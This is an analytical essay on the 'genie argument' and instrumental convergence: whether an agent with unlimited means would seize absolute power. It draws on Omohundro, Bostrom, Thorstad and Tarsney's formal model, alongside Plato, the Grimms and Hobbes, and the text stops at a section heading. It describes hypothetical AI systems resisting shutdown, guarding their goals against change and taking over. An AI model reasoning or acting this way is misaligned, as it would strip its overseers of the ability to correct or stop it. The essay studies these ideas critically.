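# Would a goal-seeking agent with unlimited resources seize power? The genie thought experiment and its limits

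## The genie argument and the terms it needs

The genie argument is a thought experiment in which an agent has a genie that grants its every wish. An agent is anything that has goals and chooses its actions to reach them, such as a person, a company or a machine. According to the argument, the agent's wishes will lead it step by step to absolute power, whatever it wanted at the start. This conclusion matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence because a very capable AI, much like the genie's owner, would get most of what it tried to get. If the argument works, such a system would end up in control of everything even if its makers had given it a harmless task.

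The argument has no canonical text, and the version here combines parts that several people wrote separately. An early part came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that, unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard formulation. The apple pie comes from Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress. Carl Sagan had remarked in *Cosmos* that anyone who wants to make an apple pie from scratch must first invent the universe (see the blog post *Carl Sagan's apple pie*, 2010). Crawford (2023) changed the ending to "you must first become dictator of the universe", which he meant as a fair summary of a view he then attacked.

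### From a pie to control of everything

1. The agent wants an apple pie, and it prefers a higher chance of getting one to a lower chance.
2. The wish meets obstacles. There are no apples in the house and the oven is broken. Wishes cost nothing, so the agent wishes each obstacle away.
3. Some obstacles are other people. The owner of the orchard will not sell, or a neighbour wants the same apples. The agent now has a reason to wish for influence over what people do.
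4. What the agent has won, it must keep. Somebody could steal the pie, take the genie, disable the agent or change its mind about pie. It has a reason to guard against all four.
5. No guard short of complete control brings the risk down to zero, since anyone who remains free to act might still interfere.
6. The surest protection is therefore control over everything and everyone that could interfere, which is absolute power.
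7. Nothing in steps 2 to 6 depended on the pie. Put chess or a cure for cancer in its place and the steps run as before.

Step 4 has the longest history. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued for the self-protection part with a chess example. If being off means playing no chess, an agent with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. The part about changing the agent's goals is less obvious. An agent that cares only about pie will judge a future in which it cares about something else by how much pie that future contains, which is probably not much.

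Step 5 is the easiest part of the argument to doubt, because it needs an agent for which a 99.99 per cent chance of success is not good enough. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes such an agent, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep acquiring resources to check again and again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in a wiki about AI alignment, describes a machine that builds fortresses around a button because its only goal is to keep the button pressed.

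Crawford replies that nobody needs a paperclip-maker that verifies its paperclips over and over, or has an economic reason to build one, because the extra certainty costs far more than it is worth. He thinks only extreme pressure to optimize turns a harmless goal into a dangerous one. This is a good objection to step 7 as a forecast about AI. It is weaker against steps 1 to 6, because the genie's wishes take nothing from the agent, and Bostrom himself limits his claim to cases where the agent gives up nothing relevant to gain more resources. Much of the argument's force therefore depends on the genie, since every precaution an actual system takes uses time or energy or makes the people around it hostile.

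Step 6 has a second gap. The argument must show that controlling everyone is a better way to secure a pie than alternatives such as offering the orchard owner twice the price, not just that control would help. Arbital illustrates the general point with a plane ticket. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets you there, and is better than staying at home if you want to go, but it is a poor plan if someone else sells the same flight for $400.

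### Goals, utility and power

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, here the pie. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal, such as the apples, the working oven, or the lock on the kitchen door. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal hard without wanting it for its own sake. Filing a tax return serves most people's ends, as Bostrom observes, but no one would say that people have a drive to file tax returns. Likewise, the genie argument does not assume that the agent craves power, and the pie-lover in the seven steps might even dislike ruling the world.

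Most versions of the argument treat the agent as an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$, its utility, which records how much the agent wants that outcome. It then scores each available action $a$ by weighting those numbers with their probabilities:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

The agent picks an action with the highest score. If it gives every outcome with a pie the value 1 and every outcome without one the value 0, then the expected utility of a plan is the probability that the plan yields a pie. The agent will therefore take even a tiny improvement in that probability if it gives up nothing to get it, which is the preference in step 1. The formula doesn't restrict what an agent may want, but it does assume something about how agents choose means. That assumption doesn't always hold, since people often settle for an option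 that is good enough.

Two theses from Bostrom's paper extend the argument from one agent to agents in general. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that an agent clever enough to take over the world would also be too wise to want to.

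The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. Bostrom writes that attaining any of several values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations, so these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis is about most goals, not all of them. In an example from Arbital, someone whose final goal is that a particular oak tree should stand will not cut it down for timber, even if nearly everyone else would find the timber useful. Likewise, step 6 does not apply to an agent whose final goal is to hold no power over anybody.

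Power needs a definition that does not mention what the agent wants, because otherwise it is trivially true that every agent wants power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which treats the question formally, defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. Absolute power is then the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Seizing power means taking control from others against their will, which excludes cases where others hand power to the agent or the agent has had it all along.

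### Useful, sought, and sought at any price

The word "convergent" can cover several different claims. Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and formulates a third, stronger one, which he thinks the case for catastrophic risk depends on.

Thorstad's weakest claim, Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. It does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even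 if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, fewer would rob a bank for money, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks so few seek such control at least partly because most people find world domination unattractive, and not just because they lack the opportunity.

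Where does this leave the pie? At best, steps 1 to 6 establish Goal Realization for power, together with Goal Pursuit for an agent that has no other goals. The conclusion that any agent with a genie would climb all the way to absolute power needs the reach of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: nearly all agents, and no stopping point. (It does not need the word "catastrophic". Whether total control would be a disaster for everybody else is a separate matter, and Thorstad's label settles it in advance.)

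The genie argument depends heavily on the agent having only one goal. Suppose that baking at home yields a pie 98 times in 100, and that taking control of all the neighbours first yields one every time. An agent that cares only about pie takes control. Now suppose the agent puts a weight $w$ on its neighbours' freedom and $1-w$ on the pie. Baking at home scores $0.98(1-w)+w$ and taking control scores $1-w$, so even a slight concern for the neighbours' freedom, with $w$ above about 0.02, makes baking at home score higher. But if baking at home works only half the time, $w$ has to be greater than one third.

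The two cases differ in the agent's fallback value, which is how well its final goals fare if it does not try to seize power. An agent with a better fallback needs less decency to stay peaceful. The orthogonality thesis still allows for an agent with $w$ at exactly zero, and that agent would gain two points by seizing power even if its fallback were excellent. The example also makes the takeover free and certain to succeed, as a genie would. An attempt that might fail would be less attractive to the agent.

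### Which genie, and how unlimited

Writing about AI already uses the word "genie" in two senses other than the one used here. One comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish-granter is an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and specifies the outcome as her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. This meets his specification, which left out nearly everything he cared about. Yudkowsky's subject is the complexity of human values, and he points out in a note of May 2024 that the example does not involve an AI. In the genie argument, by contrast, the owner gets what it really wants, and any harm falls on other people.

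The other use comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a genie is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15* explains. Bostrom contrasts it with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Arbital's *Oracle* equates his genie with an AI that pursues limited goals set by its user. In Bostrom's usage the AI is the genie and a human gives the orders, whereas in the genie argument the AI (or the person, or the king) makes the wishes.

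Even with the right genie in view, "unlimited resources" can mean at least three things, and the argument fares differently on each.

"Unlimited resources" can mean material plenty, where the agent has all the goods it can use but no control over other agents. For example, it has any number of apples and ovens, but an orchard owner can still refuse it. This completes step 2 but not step 3. Other people remain a source of risk, so an agent that wants certainty still has a motive to control them. But its fallback value is very high, and for most goals there is little left to gain.

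It can mean a perfect genie, which grants every wish, including wishes about other agents, and which nobody can take away. The phrase "grants every wish" most naturally suggests this reading, but the argument then fails. An owner who can bring about any outcome with certainty has absolute power before making a single wish, so it has nothing left to seize. Steps 2 to 6 then describe things an all-powerful agent might do, rather than how it gains power. It might equally wish for one pie, perfectly safe, and for everyone else to carry on as they please. The remaining question is how such an agent would use its power, which Yudkowsky put to the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

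It can also mean a revocable genie, which grants every wish for now but which someone could take away. The argument is strongest here, because the owner has a great deal to lose and the means to protect it. An obvious early wish is that nobody can ever take the genie away. If the genie grants that wish permanently, it becomes a perfect genie, and if the people who could have withdrawn it object, the owner has seized power from them. If the genie refuses wishes about its own ownership, the owner has to deal with those people by other means, which is where step 3 properly begins. Omohundro's chess robot is in much the same position, because somebody else can reach its off switch.

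The argument raises three questions about actual and imagined agents. The first is whether an agent that is not already all-powerful really has a push toward power. The second is whether ordinary human goal pursuit is evidence of such a push. People earn, save and insure themselves whatever else they want, which looks like a mild form of steps 2 to 4. Yet hardly anyone reaches step 6, and it is difficult for an observer to tell whether scruples stop them or merely the lack of a genie. The third is whether a world under one all-powerful agent would be good for everyone else. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton. A singleton might treat its subjects very well, but they would still live under domination because it would have unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not it ever used that power.

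## Four earlier stories about unlimited power

The idea that unlimited means lead to rule over others is much older than the worry about AI. Versions of it appear in a dialogue by Plato, a German fairy tale, Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century political philosophy and a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the reason is different in each. In Plato's dialogue, nobody can punish the man who has the power. The wife in the fairy tale wants more after every gift. Hobbes's people fear losing what they have, and Yudkowsky's all-powerful agent settles everyone's fate even if it does nothing. These cases are invented, so they aren't evidence about how people behave, but they help show which reasons for seeking power any agent would share and which belong only to agents of a particular character.

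### Impunity

In Plato's *Republic*, a young man called Glaucon explains where justice comes from. He reports that people say "to do injustice is, by nature, good; to suffer injustice, evil", and that the evil outweighs the good. On this view, anyone strong enough to wrong others and never suffer for it would have no reason to stop. Most people are not that strong, so they agree on laws that forbid everyone to do wrong.

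Glaucon then imagines someone who is strong enough. A shepherd, usually known as Gyges, serves the king of Lydia. He climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He arranges to be one of the messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

Glaucon imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He claims that we would find them "proceeding along the same road", because both would follow their own interest and only the force of law had made them act differently. A man who owned the ring and never touched other people's property would seem to onlookers "a most wretched idiot", though they would still praise him to one another's faces because each fears suffering injustice. Glaucon does not believe this himself. Plato has him put the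 case as strongly as he can so that Socrates will show what is wrong with it.

The ring gives its owner impunity and little else. The shepherd still has to get into the palace and find an accomplice. If he had wanted only an apple pie, he could have stolen the apples and had no need of the throne. Impunity removes a reason against taking the throne, but he must already have a reason for taking it. Glaucon therefore has to assume that it is human nature to take more than one's share when it is safe to do so. Thorstad denies this when he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In the earlier pie example, the ring would remove any penalty for a takeover, but it would not change the weight $w$ that the agent puts on its neighbours' freedom.

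It is hard to find out who is right by asking people. If Glaucon is correct about the onlookers, those who would use the ring have good reason to praise those who would not, and to say they would leave it alone themselves. Watching how people behave doesn't help much either, because in ordinary life laws restrain both the just and the unjust.

Plato's answer takes up most of the remaining books. In Book IV Socrates describes justice as an order within a person, in which reason governs the appetites. Books VIII and IX describe the tyrant, who has much of the freedom the ring would give but lacks this order. A single craving rules his soul, and he acts on it instead of doing what he would choose on reflection.

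The tyrant is also frightened. Socrates asks his listeners to imagine that a god picks up a rich man with his family and fifty slaves and sets them down in a wilderness where no free person can help him. In the city he didn't fear his slaves, because every other citizen would have helped him against them. In the wilderness he has to flatter them and promise them freedom. The tyrant always lives like this, and he can't travel abroad to see the sights as other citizens do. Socrates calculates that a good king's life is 729 times more pleasant than a tyrant's, and in Book X he concludes that a person should act justly with or without the ring.

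The argument from fear applies only to a tyrant whom other people can hurt. A man with a genie that made him invulnerable could ignore his slaves' opinion of him. The argument from inner disorder doesn't have this weakness, because a craving could still rule an invulnerable man. But it can persuade only an agent that cares about the condition of its own soul. It gives a person a reason to leave the ring alone, but gives none to an agent that cares only about pie.

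### Wants that grow with each gift

The Brothers Grimm, in *Grimms' Fairy Tales*, tell of a fisherman who catches a flounder, learns that it is an enchanted prince and lets it go without asking for anything in return. His wife Ilsebill thinks this was foolish and sends him back to the sea with a wish. In "The Fisherman and His Wife" she makes six wishes in all:

1. A cottage, because their shack is filthy and stinks.
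2. A stone palace, a week or two later, because the cottage and its garden are too small.
3. To be king, the morning after she gets the palace, when she looks out over the land from her bed.
4. To be emperor, as soon as she is king, because she is restless and has time on her hands.
5. To be pope, as soon as she is emperor, since a fish that can make an emperor can surely make a pope.
6. To be like God, at the next dawn, because she can't bear to see the sun and moon rise when she has not made them do so.

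The flounder grants the first five wishes. After the sixth, the fisherman goes home and finds his wife in the old shack.

Ilsebill is content with the cottage for a week or two and with the palace for one night, but being king or emperor doesn't satisfy her even for an afternoon. If she always wants half as much again as she has, no gift can be enough. This differs from Glaucon's story, in which the two men want things all along and only the law restrains them. Ilsebill shows no sign of wanting a crown until she has a palace.

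By the end of the story, power is one of her final goals and not only a means to something else. Her first two wishes are for comfort, but from the third wish on it is hard to find anything that the power is for. She has no enemies, and there is no law that she wants to pass. The only order we hear her give, as king and again as emperor, is to send her husband back to the fish to ask for a higher rank. Before her last wish, in one English version of the story from the Brothers Grimm, she says she is "very uneasy as long as the sun and moon rise without my leave". She wants the same sunrise as before, except that it should depend on her.

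That makes the tale a poor illustration of the genie argument, in which the agent wants power for the sake of its pie. The flounder can take everything back, yet Ilsebill never asks it to promise that it won't, and never tries to get control of it. An agent following step 4 of the argument would have taken such precautions early, at about the time Ilsebill asked for the cottage. Becoming like God might have given her the same protection, but she doesn't ask for it for that reason.

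The fisherman in the tale is a counterexample. He has the same access to the fish as his wife, and it owes him its life, but he calls the cottage "quite enough", says the same of the palace, and has no wish to be king. Growing wants also do not have to lead to rule over other people. Someone whose wants grew as fast as Ilsebill's could keep asking for bigger palaces for ever. She ends up on a throne because she comes to want rank, which requires people beneath her, and no quantity of goods could replace them. As emperor she has barons and dukes for servants, and as pope she has emperors kneeling to kiss her slipper. Surveys can partly answer whether many people's wants grow like hers.

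### Security against rivals

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a reason for seeking power that applies even to people who aren't greedy. He defines a person's power as the "present means" to obtain something that appears good, which leaves open what the person wants. In chapter 11 he claims that all people have a restless desire for more and more power, which stops only when they die. Unlike Ilsebill, people with this desire don't always hope for greater pleasures than they have already had, and many could be content with a moderate amount of power. They seek more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they need to live well.

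His example is kings, who have more power than anyone else and still work to secure it, with laws at home and wars abroad. Once a king feels secure, according to Hobbes, a new desire takes over. One king wants fame from a new conquest, another wants ease and pleasure, and a third wants admiration for his skill at some art. This matters for the genie argument because the kings share a reason to seek power while they feel threatened, but once the threat is gone, what they do next depends on their different final goals, only some of which call for more power.

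Hobbes argues in chapter 13 that people are nearly equal in the danger they pose to each other, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Everyone therefore has grounds to distrust everyone else, and the safest course is often to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody is left who could be a danger. Hobbes adds that some people, like Ilsebill, enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. In his view, even a few such people force everyone else to seek more power, including those who would gladly have lived within modest bounds, because nobody can survive for long by defence alone.

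A small calculation shows the structure of the argument. Suppose that $n$ rivals each have a chance $q$ per year of taking what you have, and that their attempts are independent. Your chance of keeping it for $T$ years is then

$$(1-q)^{nT}$$

With ten rivals at 1 per cent a year each, the chance of lasting ten years is about 37 per cent. With one such rival it is about 90 per cent, and with none it is 100 per cent. These chances don't depend on what you are trying to keep. A miser guarding gold and a monk guarding a vegetable garden both do better with fewer or weaker rivals. This makes Hobbes's argument the closest of the four to instrumental convergence. It supports steps 4 to 6 of the genie argument even if the agent is not greedy and does not enjoy ruling.

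The argument assumes that there are rivals. If $n$ or $q$ is zero, the agent gains no security by subduing anyone. The argument is also weaker if trying to subdue others is dangerous, which the formula ignores. Ten neighbours who each had a 1% chance of attacking you in a given year may become much more likely to attack once you start conquering them one at a time.

In chapter 17, Hobbes argues that people who love liberty, and dominion over others, nevertheless accept restraints on themselves because they foresee that this will keep them alive and make their lives more contented. Instead of each trying to rule the world, they set up a common power that keeps them all in awe. In the formula, this reduces $q$ and leaves $n$ unchanged. Step 6 leaves out this kind of alternative to seizing power, which Hobbes offers although he also gave the best reason for seizing it. His solution has a drawback,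 because the sovereign who protects people from one another has nobody above him.

### When the power is already yours

In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing on their shared blog about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build a machine that improved itself so fast that nobody else could catch up. He hoped that such a machine would act on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, rather than on its programmers' personal values. Hanson answered that many people would not be grateful, and would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them".

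A few days later, in a post called "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky in turn invited Hanson to imagine that a stranger hands him unlimited power, and asked, "What do you do with it, so as to not take over the world?" The power has no side effects, works with unlimited precision and is not bound even by the known laws of physics. It amounts to a perfect genie that nobody can take away.

Yudkowsky objects to the obvious reply, which is to do nothing, because doing nothing is also a choice. His reasoning is roughly that an all-powerful agent could cure every sick person without making anyone worse off, so if it does nothing, their illness depends on its decision as well as on the disease. Unlike an ordinary bystander, the agent can't say that a cure, or anything else, was out of reach. Yudkowsky refers to the old problem of evil, attributed to Epicurus, in which a god who could prevent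 evil but isn't willing to must be malevolent. Handing the decision to other people doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is responsible for what follows from that too, and Yudkowsky asks anyone who proposes it to explain how it differs from doing nothing.

He concedes that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and that a person who declined to act because they didn't trust themselves not to destroy the world would have done the right thing. He also admits that it stretches ordinary language to say that you took over the world by leaving it alone. Earlier in the argument with Hanson, he had rejected the view that choosing not to control people is just another way of controlling them, because he thought it would make George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

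These concessions limit what the argument proves. An all-powerful agent can't avoid responsibility for how things turn out, because it could have made them turn out otherwise. It can still avoid ruling, if ruling means giving orders and enforcing them. If a single agent could cure a disease and never did, the same patients would die as in a world where nobody could cure it. But they would have somebody to blame, and they would depend on the agent's will even though it had never interfered with them.

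Yudkowsky also argues that an all-powerful owner cannot defend harsh measures as necessary, as rulers often do, because such an owner has no need to crush enemies or watch for rebels. One who does so anyway is "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". In Hobbes's terms, security is no longer an excuse because no rival could do the owner any harm.

Someone with unlimited power also can't settle what to want by wanting more. Yudkowsky recalls that he once thought it best to become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realized that however large a mind he made, he could always make a larger one. He had to ask what the intelligence was for, just as someone with unlimited ice cream has to decide what to do with it. Ilsebill could put that question off because there was always another rank above hers.

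### Hanson's ring, and ways to give it up

Hanson first answered a different question, about whether to take the power. He described a ring of power, like Tolkien's rather than Plato's, on a pedestal with a dozen people standing around it. Whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. He said he would grab it if he believed that no deal was possible, that somebody else was about to take it, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

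Even a well-meaning person could have this reason to seize power. It resembles Hobbes's case for striking first, because both depend on rivals and the lack of an agreement. But Hobbes's people fear for themselves, while Hanson's worry is about what the winner would do with the ring. The reason also applies to everyone around the pedestal who thinks well of their own judgement, probably most of them.

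Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had the ring and only had to say what he would do with it. Hanson said that he would think very carefully and take advice. Yudkowsky called this an evasion, and asked what advice Hanson would give if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring. Hanson said he would advise against sudden moves. He didn't know what he would conclude after careful thought, and he saw little point in working out an answer now when the problem seemed unlikely to arise. He approved of somebody working on it, but objected that too many people might overestimate the chance of such a scenario and neglect more important ones.

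A reader pointed out that about 100 people die every minute that the owner of unlimited power delays using it. Another replied that an owner who is free of the laws of physics could bring them back. Delay therefore does no lasting harm if the power is unlimited, but may do great harm if it is merely enormous. Later, under the same post, a reader estimated that about 6 million people would die during a three-week delay, assuming a world of 7 billion people who live for 70 years on average. He thought the delay might still be worth it if people could use the time to choose their own future. In his view, a person who finds the perfect house and decides to move there is better off than one whom the authorities force to move into the same house.

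Other readers looked for a way to have the power without ruling. One said he would rather see the ring destroyed, or broken into smaller pieces and shared more evenly. Destroying it ends everybody's dependence on the owner but leaves the sick uncured. Giving it to somebody else only changes who the owner is. Breaking it into pieces spreads the power but also brings back the rivals and Hobbes's problem. The owner of one piece can lose it to the owner of another, or to several acting together.

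Another suggestion was to limit the power with rules. The world would consist of many states, each with its own constitution, and people could live in any state that would accept them. Each state would get resources in proportion to its population, and a few universal rules would override all the constitutions. One reader objected that a state which can only expel people has no defence against those who break its rules and then move on. Another objected more generally that letting everyone choose for themselves favours individualists. If you give each individual what he or she wants, you destroy every collectivist or traditional way of life, and the people who valued those ways of life will curse you for it.

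Yudkowsky's own picture also relied on rules. He imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world that works by better rules, "fading into the background" and finally disappearing when nobody needed it any more. He added that this was only his personal view and that he had no right to build it into an AI. The disappearance matters more than he suggests, because as long as the owner of unlimited power can repeal the rules, people keep their freedom only because the owner lets them. The rules protect them fully only if the owner uses that power to make repeal impossible, and after that the owner's power is no longer absolute.

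### What is left under each kind of plenty

Suppose first that the agent has all the goods it can use but no control over other people. This satisfies its wants for goods, however fast they grow, but not any want for rank, so Ilsebill would still have a motive to seek a throne and her husband would not. Unlimited goods don't bring impunity, since they don't hide the agent from the law. Hobbes's reason is weaker but still applies. Theft hardly matters to an agent that can replace whatever is stolen, but other people could still kill or imprison it. Yudkowsky's point about inaction applies in part. The agent is responsible for hunger that it could have relieved, but it could relieve hunger without ruling over anyone.

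The owner of a perfect genie has no security reason to seize power, because nobody can threaten them. They can also act with complete impunity, so Yudkowsky's point applies in full. Whether other people suffer then depends almost entirely on the owner's final goals, which makes Glaucon's question about what the just man would do with the ring the most important one to answer. An owner who likes domination will dominate others, while one who wants only pie has no need to control anyone but wouldn't object to using up the world to make it.

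A revocable genie, which grants every wish until somebody takes it away, makes Hobbes's reason as strong as it can be. One reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about power that is large but finite. The owner again has to decide whether to watch for threats and whether to stop others from gaining the same power, and can again plead necessity. But revocability also gives the owner a reason for restraint. Ilsebill's genie was revocable, and she lost everything by asking it for too much. An owner who knows they might lose the genie the same way may prefer to stop after wishing for a palace.

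Of the four reasons, only Hobbes's would apply to an agent that has no desire for rank, no wish to harm anyone and no concern for the sick. An agent with almost any goal can have something to lose and somebody who might take it. Such an agent has a real reason to seek power, but we can't tell from this how strong that reason is.

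## A decision model in which absolute power is on offer

The strength of an agent's reason to seek power depends on how much more it could get with the power than without it. Tarsney compares these outcomes in a mathematical model that assumes very little about what the agent wants. In the model, agents with unknown goals tend to favour power, but for many pairs of positions we can't say in general which one such an agent would choose. Absolute power is an exception, because no agent of the kind he describes would prefer another position to it. Whether such an agent should risk what it already has for a chance at absolute power requires a separate calculation.

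### Positions as sets of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy is a plan that covers every choice the agent might face, and it may include tossing a coin. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery.

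Suppose the outcomes are that the agent has pie, cake or bread for dinner. In a café that serves only pie and cake, it can have either for certain, or any gamble between them if it lets a coin decide. In a café that serves all three, it can have any lottery over them. Each position in a tree therefore comes with a set of lotteries, and the agent values the position by the best lottery it can get there. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries available from position $t$, and $l(o)$ is the probability that lottery $l$ gives to outcome $o$, the value of the position is

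$$u(t)=\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}(t)}\sum_{o} l(o)\,u(o)$$

Since we don't know what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. He puts three conditions on the draw. It must not favour any outcome over another, so an agent that loves pie and hates bread is as likely as one that loves bread and hates pie. It must give every range of utilities a nonzero probability. And it must give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. He does not assume that the utilities are evenly spread or independent of one another. Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function drawn this way, maximises expected utility, and picks at random when options tie.

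He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which offers more power. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The claim has to hold for every draw that meets the three conditions. "Absolute" here describes how reliably agents choose more power, not absolute power itself.

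### Four ways to have more power

Informally, Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways, and Propositions 1 to 4 give the strength of convergence for each.

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |
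| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and also every slight adjustment of it in any direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B, with something to spare, if we swapped the names of some outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A would contain B in its interior if we swapped the names of some outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

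The café that serves pie, cake and bread offers more power by inclusion than the café that serves only pie and cake. Agents whose favourite is bread do better there, and the others, who do equally well at either café, toss a coin. If no agent has two favourites, a random agent goes to the café with the larger menu two times in three.

The proof of Proposition 1 works in the same way. Every lottery in B is also available in A, so no agent strictly prefers B. But some agents strictly prefer a lottery that only A offers. Because the agent can mix any two lotteries in B, they form a convex region, meaning one without dents. For any point outside such a region, there is a direction in which that point lies further out than every point in the region. A utility function that rises in that direction ranks the extra lottery above everything in B. So do all utility functions close enough to it, and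 there is some chance of drawing one of these. Some agents therefore strictly prefer A, none strictly prefers B, and indifferent agents choose by coin toss.

To illustrate Proposition 2, suppose one vending machine delivers each of three dishes with probability one third. A second machine lets the agent raise the chance of any one dish to a half, which leaves a quarter for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three dishes does better with the second machine, because it can move some probability towards a dish it likes more. In general, if the agent's best lottery in B lies strictly inside A, the agent can use A to shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

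Agents will even take risks to gain an advantage of this kind. An agent that gives pie a utility of 1 and the other dishes 0 would accept a risk of almost one in three of being given bread outright, if it could otherwise use the second machine instead of the first. An agent that likes pie and cake equally and only dislikes bread would accept a risk of up to one in nine. By contrast, agents that don't want bread would take no risk to move from the café with two dishes to the café with three.

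The two permuted definitions rest on the idea that, if we don't know what the agent wants, it shouldn't matter which outcomes it can influence. They let us compare many more positions, but they predict less. Suppose B offers a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of pie, 1/3 of cake and 1/6 of bread. A offers a choice between two lotteries. One is B's lottery with pie and cake swapped, and the other has a 1/6 chance of pie, 2/3 of cake and 1/6 of bread. A has more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer pie to cake choose B, agents that prefer cake to pie choose A, and the two groups are equally likely. The extra lottery in A helps only agents that would have chosen A anyway, which is why Proposition 3 gives only weak convergence.

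Permuted interiority does better, but an agent may still prefer a narrow range of lotteries with outcomes it likes to a wide range with outcomes it doesn't. If one position guarantees a 90 per cent chance of pie and the other offers many lotteries that would each probably yield bread, an agent that wants only pie will choose the first.

Several familiar instrumental goals are special cases. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. If a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, it has at least as much power by inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority to the extent that they help with any goal. Tarsney admits that all of these arguments are idealized. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position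 offers every option the other does, and the first two definitions don't apply.

### Easy to please and hard to please

According to Proposition 5, no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents choose. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of power, which the three dishes can illustrate.

The first kind is a veto. The agent rules out one dish, and the other two each have a probability of 0.5. The second is a boost. The agent picks one dish, which gets a probability of 0.6, and the other two get 0.2 each. An easily pleased agent gives two of the dishes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. With the veto it is certain of a dish it likes, so its expected utility is 1, compared with 0.8 for the boost. A hard-to-please agent gives one dish a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 with the veto and 0.6 with the boost.

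Tarsney's three conditions allow one draw in which nearly every agent is easily pleased and another in which nearly every agent is hard to please. No complete ranking of the veto and the boost fits both draws. Ranking the veto higher is wrong for almost every agent in the second draw, and ranking the boost higher is wrong for almost every agent in the first. Ranking them level would require random agents to choose each equally often under every draw, which they don't do in either of these.

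Agents in between also differ in which option they choose. If an agent's best dish is worth 1, its worst 0 and the middle one $m$, it gets $(1+m)/2$ from the veto and $(3+m)/5$ from the boost, so it prefers the veto whenever $m$ is greater than one third. To say what a random agent will probably do, we would have to know how $m$ is distributed. Tarsney considers a measure that looks more neutral, the average probability the agent can give to an event, taken over all possible events. In this example it is about 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost. This ranks the veto higher, but a hard-to-please agent would still choose the boost.

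This limits the genie argument, which depends at each step on our being able to see what more power would consist of. An agent that mainly fears a few disasters has a reason to acquire vetoes, and one that cares about a single rare outcome has a reason to acquire whatever makes that outcome more likely. The two may pursue very different things, so it would be misleading to say that both are simply seeking more power.

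### Why absolute power escapes the limit

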